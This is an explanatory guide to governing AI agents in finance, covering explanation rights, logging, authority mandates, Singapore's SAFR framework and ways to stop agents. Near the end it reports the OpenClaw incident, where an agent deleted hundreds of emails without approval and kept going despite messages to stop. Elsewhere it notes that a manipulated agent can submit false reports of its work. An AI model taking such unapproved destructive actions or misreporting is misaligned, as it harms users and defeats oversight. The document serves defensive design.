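| Which decisions | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, even if a person decides, that have such effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
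| What the person can ask for | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for them | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must answer | Whoever controls the data processing | The organisation that used the system |
| Start | In force since 2018 | Unclear before 2 December 2027 |

The EU's Court of Justice explained the older right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. CK wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result, but the agency cited trade secrets.

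The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell CK how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could say that an applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

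A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. The Court also rejected national rules that exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment affects what a company has to log. The company can only explain what would have changed the result if it still has the applicant's data and the model version that produced the decision. Vendors withdraw old models, so it is safer to work out this explanation when the agent makes the decision and store it with the log entry. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, which is too short to track down a withdrawn model.

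Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in one respect, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. An applicant can therefore ask for an explanation even when a loan officer made the final decision with a recommendation-only agent. However, the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, has argued that this makes it secondary to the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. "The AI assessed your file and a colleague confirmed the result" describes the AI's role but gives no reasons that an applicant could dispute.

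The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. Before the amendment, the Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. An applicant who invokes Article 86 today could therefore be told that no system is high-risk yet. The GDPR right is the safer basis for now, at least for fully automated decisions.

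### Patients who do not know that software diagnosed them

People can only ask for an explanation if they know that an automated system was involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines diagnostic systems in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana whose results can take effect without a clinician's review. Even developers may be unable to interpret how a model reached its result. The paper separates this technical failure from a second one, which is that nobody tells the patient that software made the assessment, what it can get wrong or how to request a human review.

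Clinics in Tanzania use software called CAD4TB to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It can run without internet access or a trained reader on site, which is why clinics use it where radiologists are scarce. An early validation study measured an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning that if one person with tuberculosis and one without are picked at random, the software gives the higher score to the person with the disease 84% of the time. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients don't learn that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong.

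They propose informing patients in plain terms and in their own language, letting them have a person review the result before it takes effect, and adapting explanations to the listener. One spoken sentence from a health worker can be more useful to a patient than a long consent form. Suppose a clinic uses software to screen 1,000 people for tuberculosis. Twenty have the disease and the software finds 18, so the other two go home believing they are healthy. If the health worker says that a computer read the X-ray, that it misses about one case in ten and that anyone still coughing in two weeks should return, those two have a reason to come back.

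Brown and Yamoah partly acknowledge their proposal's limits. They interviewed no patients, so it is unclear how many already know about the software, and they present their principles as hypotheses. The right to a human review is also hardest to provide where patients most need it. If the nearest radiologist is a day's journey away, requiring a review before any action could delay treatment for people whose X-rays nobody would have read without the software. A clinic could instead start treatment or further tests at once and send only disputed results to a remote reader.

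Explanations to patients also depend on the log. If the clinic discovers that someone had set the software's cut-off score too high for three months, it can call people back only if it recorded each score, the cut-off in use at the time and a way to reach the patient.

### What logging costs

Storage is cheap for the payment company. If each of the 360 small payments takes 15 tool calls and each call produces four kilobytes of text, the log grows by about 22 megabytes a day. Copies of all 400 invoices at two megabytes each add 800 megabytes a day. Over a year of 264 working days, the total is about 217 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A card-fraud system that stores 20 kilobytes for each of ten million purchases a day needs far more space, at 73 terabytes a year.

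Reading the records takes far more time than keeping them. At two minutes per payment, checking the log of every small payment would take 12 hours a day, while checking 20 chosen at random takes 40 minutes. If 1% of the payments are wrong and the reader recognises every error, a day's sample has only an 18% chance of containing one, but a month's 440 samples have a 99% chance. Random sampling can therefore reveal a recurring problem but will probably miss a single fraud. The company can also check every refusal, handover and unusually large payment, as long as it counts these separately when estimating the error rate.

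The company should keep full details of every payment and have people review only a sample. It cannot know in advance which payments will be wrong, so if it stored full details for only 5% of payments, it would lack them for about 95% of the wrong ones. Discarding details is more reasonable for actions that could do little harm even in large numbers.

Summaries also save time, since a manager may need only one line a day, such as "360 payments, €358,000 in total, four refusals and two handovers". Ordinary software should count these from the log. A language model can add a description of unusual cases, but each statement should link to the log entries behind it, since the model might leave out the most important one.

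Every stored invoice and email also adds to the personal data and business secrets that an intruder could steal. Tiered retention limits this by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. The periods below are examples for the payment company.

| Part of the record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent read but did not use | 60 days | Suppliers usually chase a missed invoice within that time |
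| Tool calls, inputs and limit checks | 16 months | The annual audit may reach a January payment in April of the next year |
| Invoice, approval, authority and bank result | As long as accounting law requires | Proof of the payment |
| Anything linked to an open dispute or incident | Until the case closes | Routine deletion would destroy evidence |

If the system were high-risk under the AI Act and the emails formed part of its automatic log, the first period would have to rise to at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

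Deleting data can conflict with keeping a log that nobody may alter. One solution is to keep the emails and invoices outside the hash chain and put only their fingerprints in it. The company can then delete an email without breaking the chain. However, someone could recover short data, such as a phone number, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number and looking for a match. To prevent this, the company can add a random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, then delete that value when it deletes the data.

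A company can have a retention policy and still be unable to use its records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Can an outsider reconstruct 20 actions?

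To test the records, someone outside the team tries to reconstruct 20 randomly chosen past actions, each within a set time such as 30 minutes. With that limit, the test takes at most ten hours. For each action, the tester should be able to state what the agent saw, which version was running, which limits or approvals applied, what the agent did and what changed.

The company should sample the payments from the bank statement rather than the log, because a payment missing from the log could otherwise never be selected. Refusals and handovers don't appear on a bank statement, so the tester should trace a few of them separately, starting from the payment service's error reports and the clerks' inboxes. If large payments are rare, the company should also sample them separately, since 20 payments chosen from all 400 a day would include only about two large ones.

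| What the tester finds | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The bank shows a payment that the log does not | Someone or something can pay without going through the logged route |
| The log and the bank disagree about the result | The log contains what the agent believed, not what happened |
| The invoice has changed since the payment | The log stored a link instead of a copy |
| The version is unknown | After an error, nobody can find the other payments it affected |
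| A limit check has no figures | Nobody can show that the limit worked |
| The approver's screen is missing | The company cannot tell a careless approval from a misleading request |
| Events appear in an impossible order | The systems' clocks disagree |
| The answer is right but takes three hours | The data exists, but the systems share no common reference number |
| The tester has to ask the agent's developers | Part of the record exists only in their heads |

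The company should close the unlogged route first, because payments made through it may also bypass the agent's limits. Slow answers matter less for an annual audit than for a fraud in progress, when the company may have only hours to ask the bank to recall the money.

Twenty successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because the true share of payments that are impossible to reconstruct could still be as high as 14%. If that share were one in ten, the test would find at least one about 88% of the time. A company that needs more certainty can repeat the test each quarter with new payments, and should do so after any change to the agent or its tools.

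The tester may also find a payment with a complete technical record but nothing to show who authorized it. Better logging cannot fix this, because the log entry has to refer to a mandate that someone actually gave.

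## Recording who authorised an agent and within what limits

The mandate behind a payment belongs in the authority record, which the payment service has to check before the money leaves.

### The fields of an authority record

Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, argues that an agent's identity is not enough once it works with other organisations. Its authority must also be explicit, limited, auditable and revocable, and every recipient must interpret it in the same way. For the bounded autonomous payment agent, a record that meets these conditions could look like this:

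| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The finance director, who may commit up to €500,000 a day |
| Agent | Payment agent, version 14, with its own bank credential |
| Task | Pay invoices that match an open order and a delivery note |
| Permitted actions | Send a payment; put a payment on hold |
| Forbidden actions | Add a payee; change bank details; change its own limits |
| Amounts | €5,000 per payment and €400,000 in any 24 hours |
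| Recipients | Known suppliers, each at an account number that the purchasing manager has confirmed |
| Conditions | The logging service is working |
| Expiry | 31 March, or any change of version |
| Power to delegate | None |
| Who can revoke it | The finance director or the manager on duty |

The record must first name a person or body that can answer for the agent. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, whereas an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. The law does not fill this gap. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. The record therefore cannot shift responsibility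 to the agent, but it is good evidence of who accepted that responsibility. The finance director cannot delegate more authority than they hold, so a limit of €600,000 a day would need the board's consent.

Listing forbidden actions in the record protects against later changes to the permitted actions, even though the payment service should already refuse anything the record does not permit. If someone widens the permitted actions to "manage supplier payments", the ban on adding payees still applies, provided the software always gives bans priority over permissions.

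### What changes with the kind of agent

A recommendation-only agent mainly needs authority to access data. Companies often let such an agent use an employee's login, which gives it access to everything the employee can open. If the payment clerk also runs the payroll, the agent can read everyone's salary. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* instead limits an agent to a subset of its user's permissions, enforced by software. Here the subset would cover invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes, accompanied by a list of the people who may see the agent's advice.

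With an approval-dependent agent, each approval must apply to one exact action. The payment service can ensure this with the same kind of fingerprint that protects the log:

a = H(payment number, invoice, account number, amount, currency, deadline)

The service calculates the fingerprint when it shows the request to the clerk and stores it with the approval. Just before sending the money, it calculates the fingerprint again from the payment it is about to make. Suppose the clerk approves €43,200 for 36 pumps, the last four pumps arrive an hour later, and the agent raises the amount to €48,000. The fingerprints don't match, so the approval is void and the clerk has to decide again. The service must also mark each approval as used. Otherwise, an agent that tries again after a lost connection could pay twice on a single approval.

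A bounded autonomous agent needs a standing mandate, which software checks before every action. Checking the total is harder when payments run in parallel. Suppose the agent has paid €396,000 in the past 24 hours and two copies of it each propose a €3,000 payment at the same moment. Each copy calculates a new total of €399,000, but the two payments together bring it to €402,000, which is over the limit. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes a control system for financial agents that reserves the amount before giving final authorisation. Once the first copy had reserved €3,000, the second copy's payment would exceed the limit. The system later reconciles the reservation with the outcome of the payment. If the bank rejects the payment, the money becomes available again, but if the connection fails, the reservation should stay until someone knows the result.

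### A €4,800 payment to a changed account

A known supplier sends an invoice for €4,800. It matches an open order and the goods have arrived, so the agent proposes to pay it. But someone changed the supplier's account number in the company's records yesterday.

| Field | What the payment service compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Version 14 against version 14 | Pass |
| Task | Invoice against order and delivery note | Pass |
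| Permitted actions | "Send a payment" is on the list | Pass |
| Amounts | €4,800 against €5,000; €214,800 in 24 hours against €400,000 | Pass |
| Expiry | Today against 31 March | Pass |
| Recipients | New account number against the confirmed account numbers | **Fail** |

The recipients field has to stop this payment, which it can do only because it includes the account number. If the entry were just "known suppliers", the name would match and the payment would go through. A lower amount limit would not help, since a fraudster can send a smaller invoice.

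Letting the field refer to whatever account is currently in the supplier's record would be just as dangerous, because anyone who can edit that record could then extend the agent's mandate without the finance director knowing. A fraudster who persuades a clerk to change an account number would in effect have authorised payments to himself. The confirmed account numbers therefore need a separate list that neither the agent nor the clerk who edits supplier records can change.

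After the refusal, the payment stays on hold while the purchasing manager calls the number in the original contract. The company handles about 30 account corrections a month, so confirming them all takes about five hours at ten minutes per call. If the calls prevent one fraudulent €4,800 payment a month, they save money as long as an hour of the manager's time costs less than €960.

### SAFR, Singapore's proposal for checks before execution

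On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means the moment when an agent tries to act. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, helped develop the framework. Fintech News Singapore says it is aimed at agents that act on their own, rather than those that only make recommendations for a person to review.

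Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the components, which work in this order:

1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. Software checks the agent against a registry of known agents. Nothing else happens until this check succeeds.
3. Software retrieves the rules that apply to the action. They can come from company policy, regulation, the product's terms or a mandate from the customer.
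4. A "disposition engine" compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed under observation.
5. An audit log that allows only additions records the decision.

A person becomes involved before the action only if the engine escalates it. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that influence the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how severely it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic works for a company that sells monitoring software, but the article quotes the SAFR paper at some length. The paper criticises today's escalations because they are often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record.

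The log must contain the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. An investigator could then see that the €4,800 payment was referred to a person and how long it waited for a decision.

SAFR's response to that payment would depend on the company's settings. The amount is small, but the payment is hard to reverse and the new account makes it unusual. An engine that weighs these factors together might return "observe", and the company would then receive a flag only after the money had gone. Paying only into a confirmed account should therefore be a fixed rule that other factors cannot outweigh.

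The SAFR paper acknowledges a weakness in the envelope, according to Boksic. An attacker who manipulates the agent can make it submit a false but internally consistent report of its work. For example, a forged invoice might lead the agent to state that "the account is confirmed". The payment service should therefore look up the account independently and treat the envelope's contents as unverified claims.

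Institutions can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces an envelope before each action, or place a gateway between existing agents and the systems they call. A gateway does not rely on the agent's cooperation, but it may receive only the payment instruction and not the reasons for it, and it offers no protection if the agent can reach the bank by another route.

SAFR is an industry proposal that banks may adopt. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate future ones. MAS is preparing separate guidelines on AI risk, and told parliament in August that they will cover agents. *Singapore*, by the law firm Charltons Quantum, still advises companies to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS later shaped its supervision. This is a prediction, but preparing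 for it takes little extra work if a company needs the same checks anyway.

There is less evidence that the checks work. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists routine payments, wealth management and client communication among the reported uses, but gives no figures on how many wrong actions the checks stopped. Hsu and colleagues add that outsiders cannot inspect limits that exist only inside such software. They want companies to also publish a profile of what the agent may do, though this would be worthless without software to enforce it.

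### Permission that depends on current evidence

An expiry date assumes that a mandate stays justified until that date. Shajari proposes continuous authorisation, in which an agent's permission depends on whether the evidence behind it still applies. The finance director sets a ceiling, A. Software then works out the effective authority, A_eff, which may never be more permissive than the ceiling in any respect:

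A_eff ≼ A

Evidence counts towards A_eff only if it is valid and applicable. Suppose the payment agent passed a trial with invoices in euros, and the company then buys a Polish firm whose suppliers bill in złoty. The trial result is still genuine and therefore valid, but it does not apply to the new invoices. The software could require approval for those invoices without changing the agent's authority over euro payments. After a successful trial in złoty, the agent could regain its authority up to the ceiling without a new decision from the director.

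A change to an agent's authority must also apply to actions already waiting to be executed. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. In the paper's example, a trading order is authorised under epoch 41 and joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's limit, which starts epoch 42. A system that checked authority only before queuing the order would still send it. Shajari's gateway compares the two numbers just before execution and rejects the order.

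OWASP, a software security non-profit, calls the same failure "Workflow Authorization Drift". A purchasing agent gets permission for a purchase, its user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent buys anyway using the old permission. OWASP recommends authorising each action again and limiting each permission to a task and a period.

The changed bank account affects the facts behind one payment but not the agent's general authority, so the epoch stays the same. Shajari's optional "authorisation-basis version" is a second number that records such changes. If a clerk approves the €4,800 payment to the new account at 10 am and the supplier calls at 11 am to report that someone has hacked its email, the payment still matches its fingerprint exactly, and only a check for changes in the facts behind the approval would stop it.

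All this works only if information about the change reaches the software. If the clerk takes the supplier's call and tells nobody, both numbers stay the same and the payment goes out. Shajari, an independent researcher, tested the approach only on a prototype for simulated trading. The local gateway rejected outdated orders, but the tests did not show how well the approach would work with the incomplete and late information of a real company. The company would also have to decide in advance which evidence supports which limit, and a mistake there could suspend a sound agent or leave an unsound one running.

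### Signed payment mandates and work on standards

The authority records described so far stay within one company. When an agent buys from an outside seller, the seller and the bank also need proof that someone authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, uses mandates that the user signs cryptographically, so others can detect any later change.

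AP2 handles purchases differently depending on whether the user is present. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs for those items at that price, so the approval covers only that purchase. A user who will be absent signs a small standing mandate in advance, with conditions such as "two concert tickets for at most €150 each, by Friday", and the agent may buy once an offer meets them. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and version 0.2 includes the process for absent users.

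A signature proves which key signed the mandate and that nobody has altered the text, but not that the conditions were sensible. If the user forgets to exclude resellers, the agent can buy overpriced seats with a valid mandate. Several rival standards exist, so a company should ask which mandates its bank can read before building on a standard.

NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. Its 2026 concept paper, according to Shajari, identifies changing agent identity and authorisation as an emerging problem for standards. A concept paper is not a standard, so a vendor that claims to "comply with NIST on agent authorisation" should have to say which document it means.

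### Shared credentials and forgotten mandates

A careful authority record is of little use if the payment service cannot identify which person or agent is making a request. Suppose the payment agent, a reporting agent and two clerks all use the same bank login. The reporting agent could then send a payment under the payment agent's mandate, and nothing in the log would look unusual. Revoking the login would lock out all four, so people would hesitate to do it.

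OpenAI recommends that companies distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, the software it runs in and the task. The payment agent therefore needs its own credential, linked to the finance director's mandate. NVIDIA's design goes further by creating credentials while the agent runs and replacing them for each isolated environment or call, so a thief who copies one has little time to use it.

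Mandates also fail because nobody reviews them. If the payment agent's mandate expires on 31 March and nobody has renewed it, suppliers go unpaid on 1 April. After one such lapse, a company may remove the expiry date or renew mandates automatically, but either would leave the agent with authority that no one has reconsidered. A better solution is to send the director a reminder a month before expiry, with figures on how the agent has used its authority. If the agent never paid more than €370,000 in a day and 30 of its 200 suppliers have sent no invoice for a year, the director can lower the limit and shorten the list of approved suppliers.

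The mandate also needs a new owner when the finance director leaves. The company should keep old versions of it, because a record of an agent's actions can lack the version of the policy that allowed them, as Shi and DiFranzo observe. If the limit rises to €8,000 in April, an auditor who finds a €6,000 payment during a June review needs to know whether the agent sent it before or after the change.

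### Authority passed from one agent to another

When one agent hands work to another, the second often receives an instruction without any record of who authorised it. Suppose the payment agent is allowed to delegate and asks a currency agent to pay a Polish supplier. If the currency agent receives only the message "pay 20,000 złoty", it can't tell whether the finance director authorised the payment or a forged invoice prompted the request.

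An agent that passes on its authority should never give the second agent more than it holds itself. Both must draw on the same total, because agents that each stay within their own limits can still exceed the company's limit together. The record should also state how many times an agent may pass on its authority. For most payments, once is probably enough.

*Sovereign Policy Token Transactions (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) proposes tokens that link a permission to a specific transaction and carry proof of who first granted it through the whole chain. The currency agent could then check that the chain starts with the finance director. The proposal is an individual's draft that expires in December 2026, and nobody has adopted it as a standard.

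Even a complete record can be ambiguous when it passes between companies. If a supplier's agent receives a record that says "authorised up to 5,000", it may be unable to determine whether the amount is in euros or złoty, includes tax, or applies to each order or each day. Madhira therefore proposes a portable format that independent recipients can interpret consistently, with insurance claims and supply chains as examples. Revocation must also reach every agent in the chain. If the director withdraws the mandate at 10 am but the currency agent's token lasts until 6 pm, the agent could keep making payments for eight hours. A five-minute token reduces this risk but requires more frequent checks.

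### Permitted, but not part of the task

An agent can stay within every limit and still act outside its assigned task. For example, a known supplier might email to ask for a €3,000 deposit on next year's order. Paying it would meet the mandate's limits on amount, account and supplier, but the agent's job is to pay for goods that have arrived.

People who work with agents care about the difference between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user intended. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not align with the task, and 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. One interviewee described an agent that worked in a confined environment and still asked to delete the computer's C drive. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should make the same distinction.

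The answers came from volunteers whom the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. The answers also depend on the assumption that someone sees the request. With a bounded autonomous agent, nobody sees it, so the company has to turn as much of the intention as possible into something software can check.

The task field does this for the deposit. It requires an open order and a delivery note, so the payment service rejects the payment because no goods have arrived. OpenAI similarly advises that content an agent retrieves, such as an email, should never be able to authorise a consequential action by itself. But software cannot check every intention. If the company is in a dispute with a supplier over faulty pumps and plans to withhold payment, the order and the delivery note still match. The agent will pay unless someone enters the dispute as a condition.

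### Testing one field at a time

The company can test the record by proposing payments that each violate the limit in exactly one field. It should use a copy of the payment service that cannot send real money.

| Proposed payment | Field that must stop it |
|---|---|
| €5,001 to a confirmed account | Amount per payment |
| €2,000 after €399,000 in the past 24 hours | Total amount |
| €100 to a known supplier's unconfirmed account | Recipients |
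| €100 for an order with no delivery note | Task |
| €100 from version 15 of the agent | Agent |
| €100 one minute after the mandate expires | Expiry |
| €100 from another agent that claims to act for the payment agent | Power to delegate |
| €100 one minute after the manager on duty revokes the mandate | Revocation |

Each refusal should show which field caused it. If the tester instead sent €6,000 to an unconfirmed account and the service refused, nobody would know whether the recipient check worked, because the amount limit alone would have stopped the payment.

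## Stopping an agent and limiting the harm done first

An authority record blocks payments outside the agent's mandate, but a faulty agent can also do damage within it. For example, a software fault might make the payment agent resubmit last month's invoices while the old orders are still open. Each payment may still match an order, a delivery note and a confirmed account, so the payment service lets it through. The company needs a way to stop the agent, and it should know in advance how much money will leave before the stop takes effect.

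### Seven ways to interrupt an agent

| Interruption | What it prevents | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw advice | Further decisions based on the advice | Decisions people have already made |
| Refuse approval | One waiting action | Actions someone has already approved |
| Veto during a delay | Any action still in its waiting period | Actions whose waiting period has ended |
| Pause one task | New actions in that task | The agent's other tasks |
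| Revoke a credential | Every new action that needs the credential | Instructions the bank has already accepted |
| Halt all copies | New actions by every copy of the agent | Jobs the agent has handed to other systems |
| Undo completed actions | Some of the lasting harm | Anything the recipient will not or cannot return |

A recommendation-only agent mainly needs the first of these. If it advised holding 12 invoices because of a wrong delivery record, and the clerk has already held seven, switching the agent off does not release those seven. Someone has to tell the clerk which invoices to reconsider.

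With an approval-dependent agent, the clerk can refuse any request, but this does not stop payments that are already approved and waiting to go out. If the clerk approves 40 large payments at once and notices a forged invoice a minute later, 30 of the payments may still be in the queue. The company also needs a way to pause the task, revoke the agent's credential and recall payments.

A bounded autonomous agent needs the pause and everything listed below it, and software has to trigger at least one of the stops without waiting for a person. If the cause of a fault is unknown, halting all copies of the agent is safer than pausing one task, because copies that share a model and instructions may share the fault.

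A delay with a veto suits autonomous actions that are not urgent. If the payment service holds every payment for ten minutes, and a clerk can notice a fault and cancel the queue in five, no money leaves. Most invoices are not due for days, so the delay does almost no harm. A delay would not work for a card payment at a till, and it only helps with faults that someone can notice within ten minutes, which a good forgery is not.

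### How much harm happens before a stop

The harm done before a stop is the rate of wrong actions multiplied by the loss per action and by the time until the stop works. That time includes detecting the fault, deciding to stop and waiting for the stop to take effect:

H = r × L × (t_detect + t_decide + t_effect)

Suppose the faulty agent resubmits one €5,000 invoice per second. The person on duty needs five minutes to stop it: three to notice, one and a half to decide, and half a minute for the stop to take effect. Without a limit, the company would lose €1.5 million. With the €400,000 limit, the agent can submit no more invoices after 80 seconds, before the person has noticed anything. The company would lose €400,000, and training the person to respond in four minutes instead of five would not reduce that loss.

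The limit applies to any 24-hour period, so the possible loss also depends on when the fault starts. On an ordinary Wednesday, the agent may have paid €360,000 in the past 24 hours, so a fault could lose only €40,000 at first. On Monday morning, after a weekend without payments, the full €400,000 could be lost.

Both amounts exceed the company's €20,000 maximum loss. At €5,000 a second, only software could stop the agent in time to stay within it.

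Slowing the agent down is another option. If the payment service allows at most four payments in any five minutes, the agent can still make 384 payments in eight hours, enough for the usual 360. A faulty agent could then send only four payments, or €20,000, in the five minutes a person takes to stop it, so the human stop that was useless before is now just fast enough. Hsu and colleagues list such "velocity caps" among the controls that belong in an agent's tools, along with credentials that work only for a set time.

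When losses build up more slowly, a person can stop the agent in time without any such cap. Suppose the agent overlooks an agreed discount and overpays by €40 per invoice. At 45 payments an hour, the company loses €1,800 an hour. If a clerk notices after two hours and takes another half hour to confirm the problem and pause the agent, the loss is €4,500. The company would reach its €20,000 maximum only after about 11 working hours, so even a check at the end of the day would be in time.

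A slow fault can also cause a large loss if it goes undetected for long enough. If a supplier's employee submits one false €4,800 invoice each working day and nobody notices for 30 working days, the company loses €144,000. The agent stays well below its daily limit, and the stop button works, but nobody has a reason to press it. Checking samples of payments would reduce this loss more than a faster stop would.

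The formula assumes a steady rate and a known loss per action. If the company cannot estimate one of them, it should use the worst value the limits allow.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

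In the days before, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market had missed one. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once activated it. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on to do this and had not tested the function again.

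When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders for each of them, no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. This led to over four million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 am. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", so they had 89 minutes to find the mistake. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

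Senior employees saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it, because it sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell which source a position came from.

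That account had a limit of $2 million, but no software blocked orders that exceeded it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that average rate, a hard stop at the limit would have halted the orders within a second. A stop that tight might also have interrupted normal trading at times, since the account had other uses.

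In one attempted repair, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made things worse, because further customer orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Orders kept going out while the engineers looked for the cause.

The incident cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, although the real figure would have depended on share prices. The engineers did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the system. Similarly, a company with a failing agent should stop it first and investigate afterwards.

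### Automatic limits and kill functions in trading

The SEC had adopted a rule on market access in November 2010, almost two years before the incident. As the order describes it, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also prevent clearly erroneous orders, whose price or size is out of range or which duplicate an earlier order. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

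Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached the faulty system, and nothing adequately checked the orders that came out. One price check applied to outgoing orders, but not to those that had arrived before the market opened, such as the 212. The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. The payment company could make a similar comparison by counting invoices and payments. If the payment service receives 90 payment requests in an hour when only 45 invoices came in, it should refuse the extra 45.

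A kill function halts the system that sends orders, which goes further than refusing a single order. Knight had one in another part of the firm that automatically shut down certain trading strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The order-sending system had no comparable procedure for halting when it behaved unusually.

The order also faults Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Employees may hesitate to use a kill function if they have to weigh its consequences during an emergency. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting even part of its systems could have affected many customers.

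The payment company can decide in advance when to stop the agent. Suppose an unnecessary one-hour halt costs €200 in staff time and late fees, while a real fault could cost €20,000. Stopping the agent is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault exceeds 1%. The company should therefore let anyone in the finance team stop the agent without asking a manager, and require the finance director's consent only to restart it.

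Annual reviews and certificates did not reveal the gaps at Knight. The reviews never covered what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. In the certificate, the chief executive stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The order describes the rule as it stood then, so a broker setting limits today should use the current text.

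### Asking an agent to stop and cutting off its access

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, posted that an agent had deleted email from her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a computer in her home or office.

According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails anyway, and continued while she messaged it to stop. She stopped it by running to the computer and killing its processes.

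Yue blamed "compaction". A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's work exceeds that limit, the software condenses the earlier part. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photo in lower quality, since some details are lost each time. The lost details included her instruction to wait. She had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

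The account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete the emails. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raises the possibility that it never happened. The article also notes that Yue's screenshots show "do not do that" and several variations on "stop", but never the word "stop" alone.

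That detail matters because OpenClaw treats the two differently. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a task if the user sends them as a separate message, such as "stop" or "please stop". By default, any other message sent during a task reaches the model at its next pause between steps, and what happens next depends on the model's response. A user can change this setting so that every new message aborts the current task. The list of abort phrases now includes "do not do that", which OpenClaw may have added since the incident.

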